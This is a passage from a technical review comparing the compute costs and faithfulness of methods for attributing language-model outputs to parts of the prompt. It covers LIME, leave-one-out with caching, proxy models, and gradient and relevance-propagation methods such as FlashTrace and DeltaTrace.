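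Basu and Chakraborty's work suggests another weakness, the lack of a comparison with random deletions. In a separate experiment, they applied the deletion test to the written reasoning steps of ten much larger models. They counted a drop of at least 0.5 as a pass, then checked whether a comparison with random sets of steps gave the same result. The results differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the deletion test gave a pass that the random comparison didn't support. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the drop was 0.95, but the selected steps beat only 19 percent of the random sets, so removing almost any steps would have caused a large drop.

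Other recent evidence on model size is mixed, and it concerns explanations that models write themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that the relationship with size no longer holds beyond a modest level of ability. A model's description of its own reasoning is very different from a score computed by deleting text, so neither result shows whether LIME works better or worse on the largest models.

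Users of a very large model can test an explanation before relying on it, without settling this question. They can delete the three highest-scoring sentences, do the same with 50 random sets of three, and compare how much the target score drops. For a 2,000-token prompt, this would cost about 80 cents with Astra, if the API returns the probabilities needed for the target score.

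## Cheaper explanations from smaller models and reused computation

The last premise of the cost objection is that no method gives the same information with less compute than a great many queries to the large model. Researchers have tried to save compute by storing intermediate results, scoring large units before small ones, using a smaller model in place of the large one, and training a network to predict the scores. Storing results leaves the scores unchanged. The other three methods can save much more, but each relies on an assumption that may be false for a particular input.

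### Storing intermediate results

Each attention layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the network processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones to set their weights, then takes a weighted average of their values. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so a program can store them and reuse them for any input that begins the same way. This technique, called key-value caching, is why providers can sell cached input so cheaply.

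Leave-one-out suits caching well because each query can reuse the computation for everything before the omitted unit. Suppose a document has five paragraphs of equal length. Without caching, the model processes four paragraphs for each of the five queries, or 20 in total. With caching, it still processes four when paragraph 1 is omitted, but only three when paragraph 2 is omitted, and so on down to none, for a total of 10. For d units of equal length, caching halves the total from d(d − 1) to d(d − 1)/2. In practice, *AttriBoT* reports a speedup of about 1.6 times. Part of the gap may come from the question and the response, which follow the document and must be processed again in every query.

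LIME gains much less from reuse, because its random masks usually remove a sentence near the start. Masked inputs can also share openings with each other, but the first ten sentences can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, so few masked inputs still match after the tenth. With 1,000 random masks over 100 sentences, reusing the computation for every shared opening would save only about 9 percent of the work on the document.

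### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

MExGen's coarse-to-fine scoring saves queries by splitting only the highest-scoring sentences. *AttriBoT* applies the same idea to paragraphs and also shortens the input:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls.
2. Keep the few paragraphs with the largest falls, join them into a shorter document and discard the rest.
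3. Compute leave-one-out scores for the sentences of the shorter document.

For a document with 10 paragraphs of five sentences each, plain leave-one-out needs 50 queries of 49 sentences, or 2,450 sentences of processing. Scoring the paragraphs first takes 10 queries of 45 sentences, or 450. If two paragraphs remain, scoring their sentences takes 10 queries of nine sentences, or 90. The total is 540, so plain leave-one-out processes about 4.5 times as many sentences. In longer documents, the paragraph stage accounts for most of the processing, and the speedup approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

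The method assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. *AttriBoT* tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

Repeated information is still a problem, as it is for leave-one-out in general. If two paragraphs both give the date of a contract, the program may discard both before it scores any sentences. *AttriBoT* recommends deleting duplicate passages first. This removes exact copies, but the same fact stated in different words is harder to detect.

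### Scoring with a smaller model

A proxy model can handle all of the attribution queries. The target model writes the response, and the proxy then computes how probable that response is with each unit removed. The proxy's probabilities only have to change in roughly the same way as the target's would, so the proxy can work even if it isn't good enough to write the response itself.

On HotpotQA, leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 3.1 70B. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88, so they account for about 77 percent of the variation in the 70B model's scores. Most sentences in these documents barely matter, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the two models' scores match for the few that do.

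A more careful version uses the proxy to shortlist sentences, which the target model then rescores in a shortened document. When *AttriBoT* kept the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, the shortlist contained 85 percent of the sentences with unusually high scores under the 70-billion-parameter model. The target model could not recover the other 15 percent because it rescored only the shortlist.

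The table below gives the formulas from *AttriBoT* for the compute required on a document of d units with t tokens each. P and P′ are the parameter counts of the target and the proxy, α is the share of units on the shortlist, H is the number of sentences per paragraph, and β is the share of paragraphs kept. The speedups are for the document with 50 sentences in 10 paragraphs, a 70-billion-parameter target, an 8-billion-parameter proxy, and α = β = 0.2.

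| Method | Operations | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2Ptd(d − 1) | 1 |
| With caching | Ptd(d − 1) | 2 |
| Paragraphs, then sentences | 2Ptd[(β² + 1/H)d − β − 1] | 4.5 |
| Proxy shortlist, then target | 2Ptd[(α² + P′/P)d − α − P′/P] | 6.6 |
| Proxy alone | 2P′td(d − 1) | 8.8 |

Combining caching, paragraph scoring and a 1-billion-parameter proxy would in theory reduce the work for this document by a factor of about 635. In its experiments, *AttriBoT* reached speedups of more than 300 times, and explaining a response then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Generating a response to a HotpotQA question took 18 GPU-seconds on average, so explaining it would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds.

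When the same model handles both the queries and the answers, an explanation with N full-length queries takes as much computation as N answers, whatever the model's size. With a proxy handling the queries, the multiple becomes N × P′/P, where P′ and P are the parameter counts of the proxy and the target. Fifty queries to a 1-billion-parameter proxy take only about 0.7 times the computation of one answer from a 70-billion-parameter target, and the ratio falls as the target grows. Proxies therefore save the most computation on very large models, where the amount of computation is the main objection, provided that the proxies still behave like their targets.

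*AttriBoT* judged every method by how well it recovered the target model's highest leave-one-out scores. By that standard it matched ContextCite with orders of magnitude less compute, but ContextCite uses a wider neighbourhood and isn't meant to reproduce those scores. Proxy models from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 3.1 70B, did somewhat worse, which is a drawback for people who use a closed model with no small open relative.

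### Testing a proxy before using it

Liu and colleagues, who priced LIME for GPT-4o, don't take the match between proxy and target for granted. Before using a proxy on a task, they put it through a statistical screen:

1. Draw a random input from the task, and keep it only if both models give the same answer.
2. Compute an explanation from each model, with 1,000 masked inputs.
3. Measure how often each explanation's surrogate correctly predicts the target's answer on masked inputs. Call these accuracies q(proxy) and q(target).
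4. Record the margin, q(proxy) − 0.9 × q(target).
5. Repeat until the average margin is clearly above or below zero, or until 50 inputs have gone by.

After n inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average margin is

average margin ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the margins and t is a constant close to 2 for all but the smallest samples. The proxy passes if the whole interval lies above zero. It fails if the whole interval lies below zero, or if the matter is still undecided after 50 inputs.

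After a proxy passes, the program still checks it on each new input by having both models answer the unmasked input once. If the answers agree, the user gets the proxy's explanation. If they differ, the program runs the full 1,000 queries on the target instead.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 12 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The proxies were all small enough to run on one consumer GPU. For GPT-4o, the average saving was 90.5 percent. The published ratios give that average only if the proxy runs free on the user's own hardware. With the best proxy at API prices, the average saving is 87.4 percent.

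The next table shows how many times cheaper the best proxy made LIME at API prices. SST contains sentences from film reviews, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and Natural Questions contains search queries with short written answers.

| Target | Input price per million tokens | SST | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.88 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
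| Qwen 2.5 72B | $0.56 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.27 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 9.5 |

A proxy saves less when the target model is cheap, because the proxy's price is then a larger share of the total cost. The Natural Questions dataset is an exception, because the best proxy there was often a tiny Qwen model that its owner, Alibaba, offers for free.

The savings on MMLU are small for a different reason. The screen and the fallback together take up 18 percent of the original cost, so even a free proxy would make GPT-4o's explanations only 5.6 times cheaper. On Natural Questions they take up only 4 percent, about the cost of eight explanations out of 200.

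The screen can be expensive for small jobs, and it isn't worth running for a single explanation. In the worst case it needs 50 explanations from the target model, as many as the $100 prompt-shortening job that Liu and colleagues considered too expensive. The developer in that example would save money only if the screen finished early, as it must have on Natural Questions.

The screen seems reliable by its own standard. In the experiments, 98.9 percent of the proxies that passed met that standard on the full data. The error rate could in principle be well above 5 percent, because checking a 95 percent interval after every input gives many chances for a wrong result. With LIME, the screen also rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the proxies that were good enough, but those mistakes only cost money.

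Liu and colleagues also checked whether the proxies' explanations were useful. They removed the lowest-scoring worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts for as long as its performance stayed above 90 percent of the original level. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5 percent of the examples using GPT-4o's own Kernel SHAP scores, 55.4 percent using a proxy's scores, and 45.9 percent at random. They describe the proxy as reaching 91.3 percent of the performance of GPT-4o's own scores. By the same measure, random removal reaches three quarters, so I would put more weight on the gain over random removal. The proxy's gain was about two thirds of the gain from GPT-4o's own scores.

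In the other test, they added misleading examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80 percent, then deleted every example with a negative score. The proxy's scores worked almost as well as GPT-4o's. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, accuracy recovered to 90.7 percent with the proxy's scores and 91.5 percent with GPT-4o's, compared with 79.6 percent after random deletion. An example with a wrong answer probably misleads most models, so this test favours a proxy.

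### What a proxy's explanation leaves out

An explanation computed on a proxy, such as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes the proxy and may not interest someone who wants to understand GPT-4o. The screen partly addresses this objection by comparing the proxy's explanation with GPT-4o's outputs. LIME's surrogate is only an approximation of the model anyway, and if it predicts GPT-4o's answers on masked inputs, it contains information about GPT-4o even though it was fitted to the proxy.

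But the pass mark depends on how well the target model's own explanation performs, which produces odd results. The table shows how often LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers on masked versions of high-school questions from MMLU.

| Subject | All questions | Questions where the models agree | GPT-4o's own explanations | Proxy's share of GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
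| Chemistry | 58.6% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 91% |
| Computer science | 76.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 95% |
| Microeconomics | 78.9% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 92% |
| Psychology | 79.8% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 92% |
| World history | 82.7% | 85.2% | 96.8% | 88% |

By these averages, the proxy would meet the 90 percent threshold in chemistry, where it predicts GPT-4o least accurately, but not in world history, where it predicts GPT-4o most accurately. A proxy can meet the threshold simply because the target model's own explanations are poor.

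Accuracy is also a lenient measure. The pass mark in chemistry is about 72 percent, so if GPT-4o kept its original answer on 75 percent of the masked inputs, a surrogate that scored every word zero and always predicted that answer would pass. Some of the proxies' accuracy seems to come from starting with GPT-4o's original answer. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy in chemistry rose from 49.5 to 69.4 percent when Liu and colleagues counted only the questions where the two models agreed.

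The check on each input has a different weakness, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A small model may rely on a sentence in the input for a fact that the large model stored during training. The small model's explanation would then highlight that sentence, even though it had no effect on the large model's answer. Large models tend to store more facts, so such errors may become more common as the gap in size grows.

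Proxies are most doubtful on hard reasoning tasks, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge they may match large models less well. They suggest that chemistry questions often require exact calculation, where a small difference in ability can change how a model reacts to a missing word, while history questions mostly require general reading comprehension. They rely on the fallback to keep the explanations accurate, which takes more computation.

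However, the fallback only helps when the models' answers differ, and on multiple-choice questions a weak proxy will sometimes agree with the target by luck. If the target always answers correctly, and the proxy can solve 40 percent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, the models would agree on 55 percent of the questions. More than a quarter of those agreements would be lucky guesses, and the proxy's explanations in those cases would describe a guess.

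Proxies are also least likely to help find unexpected faults, the task where highlights have been most useful. Different models probably rely on the same sentence when any competent reader would. *AttriBoT* fits this, since its fastest methods agreed more closely with the sentences human annotators had marked than with the target model's own scores. An unusual behavior that only the target has will not appear in the proxy's scores, and if the behavior is rare, a screen based on averages will miss it.

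A user who needs to trust a particular explanation can still test it against random deletions on the target model. For a 2,000-token prompt, 1,000 queries to an 8-billion-parameter proxy plus a test on Astra cost less than a dollar in total, compared with $16 for 1,000 queries to Astra. The test can show that the proxy's explanation has the wrong sentences, but it can't identify the right ones.

### Using the proxy only to choose where to look

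In *Focus-LIME*, Liu and colleagues give the proxy a smaller role. It selects the part of a long document that deserves attention, and the target model provides the scores:

1. Split the document into paragraphs, score them by running LIME on the proxy, and keep the best.
2. Split those paragraphs into sentences, score them in the same way, and again keep the best.
3. Stop when the selected text is short enough.
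4. Run LIME on the target model, keeping each selected word with probability one half and leaving the rest of the document in place.

The table shows how much the probability of the target's answer fell on average in the deletion test, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy. Standard LIME scored 0 on the same documents.

| Target | Documents | 10 words deleted | 50 words | 100 words |
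|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Contracts | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Scientific papers | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contracts | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Scientific papers | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

They also compared the selected words with passages that lawyers had marked in the contracts. When Focus-LIME highlighted twice as many words as the lawyers had, it included 91 percent of theirs, so a little under half of the highlighted words were in the lawyers' passages. This is useful for finding a clause, but the comparison only measures plausibility.

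The final scores come from the target, so the proxy's habits can't be mistaken for the target's. The remaining risk is that the proxy leaves out a passage that mattered. Deleting all of the selected text and querying the target once more gives a rough check. If the answer doesn't change, the proxy probably selected the wrong passages, or the document repeats the same information elsewhere.

Focus-LIME makes caching far more useful, because everything before the selected passage is the same in every query. If the relevant clause is halfway through an 8,000-token contract, 1,000 queries to Astra would cost about $34 instead of $64. Each query to the target isn't much shorter, since most of the document stays in place.

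*RoPE-LIME*, by contrast, uses the closed model only once, to write the response. Qwen-8B, an open model, then computes how the probabilities of that fixed response change when parts of the prompt are missing. As in LIME, a weighted linear fit gives the scores. The weights depend on a distance between the original and masked prompts, based on both the meaning and the position of words. The final scores have no sign.

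The evaluation used 50 MMLU questions in which people had marked the five most influential words. With 60 masked inputs per question, *RoPE-LIME* reports a 0.563 probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, compared with 0.431 for gSMILE, which generated a new response from GPT-4o mini for every masked input. Random scores would get about 0.5, so the proxy did better than the more expensive method but only slightly better than chance.

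On HotpotQA, *RoPE-LIME* was more accurate than leave-one-out at finding the sentences that annotators had marked. The comparison somewhat favours *RoPE-LIME*, because it used the best of up to 18 settings for each text length, chosen on the same questions. More importantly, neither experiment compared the scores with the closed model's behaviour.

### Training a network to predict the scores

Someone who needs explanations for thousands of similar inputs can do most of the computation in advance, which is called amortisation. A network learns from many examples how to explain a given model's outputs on a given task, and then produces each new explanation in a single pass.

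Rahulamathavan and colleagues do this for small classifiers (110 to 355 million parameters) with a method called PLEX. They ran LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per class and trained a small network to reproduce the scores. The network compares the classifier's internal representation of each word with its representation of the whole sentence, so PLEX doesn't work with black-box access.

Computing the LIME scores used to train PLEX took about an hour, and the training took about six. PLEX then explained short sentences in 0.52 seconds each, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 masked inputs. At that rate, the time saved makes up for those seven hours after about 4,900 explanations, or sooner if the alternative is LIME with more masked inputs. PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80 percent of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55 percent, which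 is a noticeable difference in a display that highlights a handful of words.

ESCI, published by Rezaee and colleagues in August 2026, uses only text and scores the sentences of a prompt. In the first of two training stages, a network learns to tell real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, including pairs with parts missing. In the second, another network learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence, with the first network used to judge the fit. The result has 181 million parameters and needs no further queries to the target model.

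Its training takes 20,000 queries, so it saves queries overall after 20 prompts compared with LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt, but only after 1,250 prompts compared with leave-one-out at about 16.

ESCI's explanations were also less faithful than LIME's. The table shows how much better Llama-3.1-8B preserved a sentence from a short biography when given only the selected facts than when given only the rest. Rezaee and colleagues measured this by whether the new text logically implies the original sentence, how similar the two are in meaning, and how probable the original sentence remains.

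| Method | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using only the model's text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the facts | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Matching words between facts and biography | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues consider implication the best of the three measures, because the other two favor methods that pick out facts with the same wording as the biography. On implication, ESCI comes fairly close to LIME. But prompting another language model once, with no training, did slightly better than ESCI on all three measures. Simple word matching, which takes almost no computation, did far better on two of them, although it would be of little use when a response doesn't repeat the words of the prompt.

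ESCI is also a proxy, and it differs from the target model much more than a smaller language model does. It mainly learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which responses, rather than the effect of removing a sentence from a particular prompt. Its networks must be trained separately for each task and each target model. Amortisation therefore best suits a company that runs the same model on the same kind of input many thousands of times, and is of little use to someone who wants to explain a single answer.

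## Explaining long reasoning outputs with few passes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Attribution then takes more computation, because the model has to process the reasoning along with the prompt for every query. It is also more likely to miss indirect sources, like the passage with the year of birth in the ContextCite example. Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pens. She gives away 5. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 31." If a method deletes the sentence about the boxes but keeps the reasoning fixed, the probability of "The answer is 31" hardly changes.

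### Scoring each step against everything before it

One solution is to explain every step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called AttriCoT, which needs only the model's log-probabilities. The units are the S pieces of the prompt and the T steps of the reasoning and answer. AttriCoT removes each of the S + T units in turn, runs the model once on what remains, and records the average log-probability per token of every remaining output step. For output step t, it then fits the linear equation

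log-probability of step t = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ xₛ + Σ βᵣₜ yᵣ + error

Here xₛ is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if not, and yᵣ is defined the same way for each earlier output step r. The weights α and β are the attribution scores. In the example, the sentence about the boxes should get a high score for the step "3 × 12 = 36", which should get a high score for "36 − 5 = 31", and so on to the answer. A reader can follow these links back to the prompt even if the direct score from the first sentence to the answer is close to zero.

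A single forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all the later steps, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of units. With 10 prompt units and 100 output steps, 110 queries give 5,950 scores. This takes about as much computation as generating 110 answers, or roughly half as much with caching.

Like LIME, AttriCoT removes units and fits a linear model, but in the default version the fitting adds nothing. Each query removes one unit, so the linear model fits exactly and every score is a leave-one-out score. The fitting matters only in a variant with twice as many queries, half of which remove two units at random. This variant improved the results by about 1 percent at most.

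The closest earlier method is Thought Anchors, which also removes each sentence once. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the removal changes the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. This divergence is never negative, so a high score doesn't indicate whether removing a sentence made the later text more or less probable.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors on four open models, using nearly the same deletion test as for MExGen. They removed up to a fifth of the units before each output step, and a larger area is again better. The table shows how much larger AttriCoT's area was than that of the better of two Thought Anchors versions. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro and GPQA exam questions, and ZebraLogic logic puzzles. The first three models learned to reason from the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model.

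| Dataset | DeepSeek-Llama 8B | DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

AttriCoT did better except on the logic puzzles, where the two methods were nearly tied. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because its scores and the test both use the log-probability of the text the model originally wrote. Part of its lead may come from this match.

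Asking a language model which steps mattered worked much less well than AttriCoT. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model than the four that wrote the reasoning, reached areas between 62 and 143 when given a worked example, while AttriCoT reached between 139 and 231.

The scores also give a rough picture of how these models reason. The prompt strongly influences the first few steps, has less influence on the next ones, and then has more again in the middle to late part of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the prompt to check an answer they have just reached, but they haven't yet tested this.

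The paper also tests a shortcut that requires access to the model's internals. It runs the full model once, then imitates each removal by setting the attention to that unit to zero in a single layer and passing the result through a much smaller network. This took far less computation, but the areas on GSM8K were only about a third to a half of AttriCoT's.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

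Other methods that use a model's internals have done better. The simplest computes the gradient of the target score with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. It then multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass (from the output back to the input), regardless of the number of tokens.

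The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, but deleting a word is a large change. Suppose a value *h* inside the network equals another value, *a*, up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger *a*. With the original prompt *a* is 4, and with the prompt masked it is 0. The slope at 4 is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to *a*, even though masking the prompt lowers *h* from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at K points between a reference input x′ and the real input x:

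scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/K) × Σ (gradient for input i at point k)

If a were the input and K were 4, the points could be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The slopes there are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, and multiplying by the change of 4 gives the correct total of 1. In a real network, each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 points take 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that the points usually lie on a straight line, but a point halfway between two words' embeddings generally doesn't correspond to any text, so the model may behave oddly there.

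Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output logit and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the shares in every layer add up to the same logit. Each kind of operation needs its own rule for dividing a share. Under the rule for addition, if a number is the sum of 4 and 1 and its share is 10, the two parts get 8 and 2.

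Relevance is harder to divide in some transformer operations, including softmax and the multiplication of attention weights by values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for these. It passes relevance unchanged through normalisation layers, which rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. Approximating such a layer as linear around the actual input would assign over 99 percent of the relevance to a constant term, so almost none would reach the words.

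"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" tested its method on Llama 2 7B as the model predicted the next words of Wikipedia articles. The test compared the model's output when the tokens rated least important were removed first with its output when those rated most important were removed first. A larger difference is better. Random scores got about zero, the plain gradient 0.18, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and AttnLRP 10.93. The paper left Kernel SHAP out of its language model tests because it took too much computation.

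AttnLRP needs the equivalent of two forward passes and one backward pass when the program saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. It can still use too much memory. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 87 gigabytes for AttnLRP at about 3,000 tokens on models that read both images and text, compared with 31 gigabytes for the paper's own method.

### FlashTrace

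AttnLRP has trouble with long reasoning for the reason the pens example illustrates. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts in a long text and used AttnLRP to explain its correct answers. When the model answered directly, 26 percent of the tokens containing the facts ranked in the top tenth of input tokens by score, compared with fewer than 10 percent when it reasoned first. The reasoning's share of the total score rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent as the reasoning grew longer.

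Their method, FlashTrace, goes through the reasoning in stages:

1. Take the answer as the target and score every earlier token by how much it contributes to the answer's internal representation.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, weighting each of its tokens by its score from the first stage, and score the earlier tokens again.
3. Multiply the prompt's scores from the second stage by the share of the total that the reasoning received in the first, and add them to the prompt's first-stage scores.

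If the first stage assigns 10 percent to the prompt and 90 percent to the reasoning, and the second assigns 40 percent of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt's final share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Further stages could trace the rest, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra stage in their experiments.

FlashTrace is fast because it treats a long target as a single object. In attention, the contribution of token j to a later token i is an attention weight αᵢⱼ times a vector vⱼ that depends only on token j. For a whole span of target tokens, the contributions add up to

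Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σ αᵢⱼ

where both sums run over the target tokens i. The program therefore computes each vector once, whether the target has one token or 5,000.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain a 5,000-token target, while the fastest of the other methods took over 38 minutes. Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours. These comparisons exaggerate the advantage over gradient methods, because they are based on running those methods separately for each of the 5,000 tokens. Gradient methods could instead explain the log-probability of the whole response, as ContextCite does, and would then need only K forward and backward passes.

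Treating the target as one object loses a little accuracy. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, a version that traced every token separately took 11.2 seconds and scored 0.116 on a deletion test where lower is better. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128.

Stopping after one extra stage can also miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's answer depended on a police officer's cap in a photograph. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by its direct contribution and 51st along the strongest route through the reasoning, but 2nd when they added up all routes. Their method puts the direct contributions between tokens in a matrix W, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, and computes the total over all routes at once as

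γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets how much longer routes count and I is the identity matrix. On six sets of visual reasoning questions, this beat FlashTrace and six other methods on deletion tests.

FlashTrace's scores have no sign. Pan and colleagues point out that the scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the target, not directly what would happen if the token were missing.

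### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) starts by measuring a change in the output. It runs the model twice with the same response, once on the original prompt and once with all the prompt tokens to be explained replaced by an end-of-text marker. One reverse pass then divides the difference between the two log-probabilities of the response, ΔF, among those tokens.

DeltaTrace's reverse pass works like backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, but it uses secant slopes instead of tangent slopes. A tangent slope is the slope of a curve at one point, while a secant slope is the slope of the straight line between the values from the two runs. In the earlier example, the number h stops rising when a reaches 1, so the secant slope is (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.25. Suppose each unit of change in h changes the target score by 2.

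| | Tangent | Secant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from a to h | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slope from h to the target score | 2 | 2 |
| Slope from a to the target score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Credit for a, which changed by 4 | 0 | 2 |

Since h changed by 1, it accounts for a change of 2 in the target score, and the secant method passes exactly that amount back to a.

When an operation multiplies two numbers that both change, DeltaTrace assigns each number its own change times the other's average over the two runs. Suppose masking the prompt lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 3 to 1. The product falls from 1.8 to 0.2, a change of 1.6. The weight changed by 0.4 and the average value is 2, so the weight gets 0.8. The value changed by 2 and the average weight is 0.4, so the value also gets 0.8.

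At the embeddings, the program multiplies each token's slopes by the difference between its original embedding and the marker's. The results add up to the measured change:

Σ Aᵢ = ΔF

The scores Aᵢ can be positive or negative, and those of a sentence's words add up to a score for the sentence.

This property doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because many other ways of dividing ΔF would add up too. DeltaTrace's division can also depend on the order of the network's arithmetic. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, each of which changes from 0 to 1. If the network multiplies a by b first, DeltaTrace's rule gives a and b a quarter each and c a half. If it multiplies b by c first, a gets a half, and b and c get a quarter each. The Shapley values are one third each in both cases, because they depend only on the outputs.

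### Deletion results on Qwen3-8B

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. The test masks the highest-scoring prompt tokens in 20 steps and measures the area under the curve of the response's log-probability, which is rescaled to 1 for the full prompt and 0 for the fully masked one. A smaller area is better, because the log-probability should fall quickly if the method found the tokens the response depends on. The perturbation baseline masks parts of the prompt separately and measures the effect of each. The table shows nine of the 13 tasks.

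| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys in a long text | 0.095 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.239 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Follow a variable through 2 steps | 0.384 | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Follow a variable through 10 steps | 0.466 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
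| HotpotQA | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

Both newer methods did better than the perturbation baseline on every task, so on these tasks they saved computation without being less faithful. DeltaTrace had the lowest area on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace was better on the three that involve looking up several keys.

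On those three tasks, DeltaTrace nevertheless ranked more of the sentences containing the answers near the top. With eight keys, its top tenth of tokens included 13.6 percent of the relevant text, compared with 7.7 percent for FlashTrace, though this measures only plausibility.

The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because both use the end-of-text marker to mask tokens, and the test ends with the fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. A test that deleted whole sentences, or replaced them with other text, might rank the methods differently.

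DeltaTrace and FlashTrace need about the same amount of computation. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds and FlashTrace 12.16, an average of less than 0.8 seconds per explanation for each method. Peak memory was 18.76 gigabytes for DeltaTrace and 21.49 for FlashTrace, and the model itself accounts for about 16 gigabytes of each figure.

Results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a memory that it updates at each token. DeltaTrace had the lower area on nine of the 13 tasks.

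### Access to the weights and untested sizes

Gradients, AttnLRP, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace all need the model's weights and internal activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore apply these methods to their own closed models, but their customers have to rely on queries or a proxy model. AttriCoT works through queries, but only if the service returns both the full reasoning and the log-probabilities.

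Computation should not be a serious obstacle for the largest open models. On the sixteen H100s assumed earlier, one forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B over 7,000 tokens would take about 0.9 seconds, and DeltaTrace needs the equivalent of several such passes. Generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 75 seconds. Explaining the output could therefore take less time than generating it, if the software runs efficiently across all sixteen GPUs.

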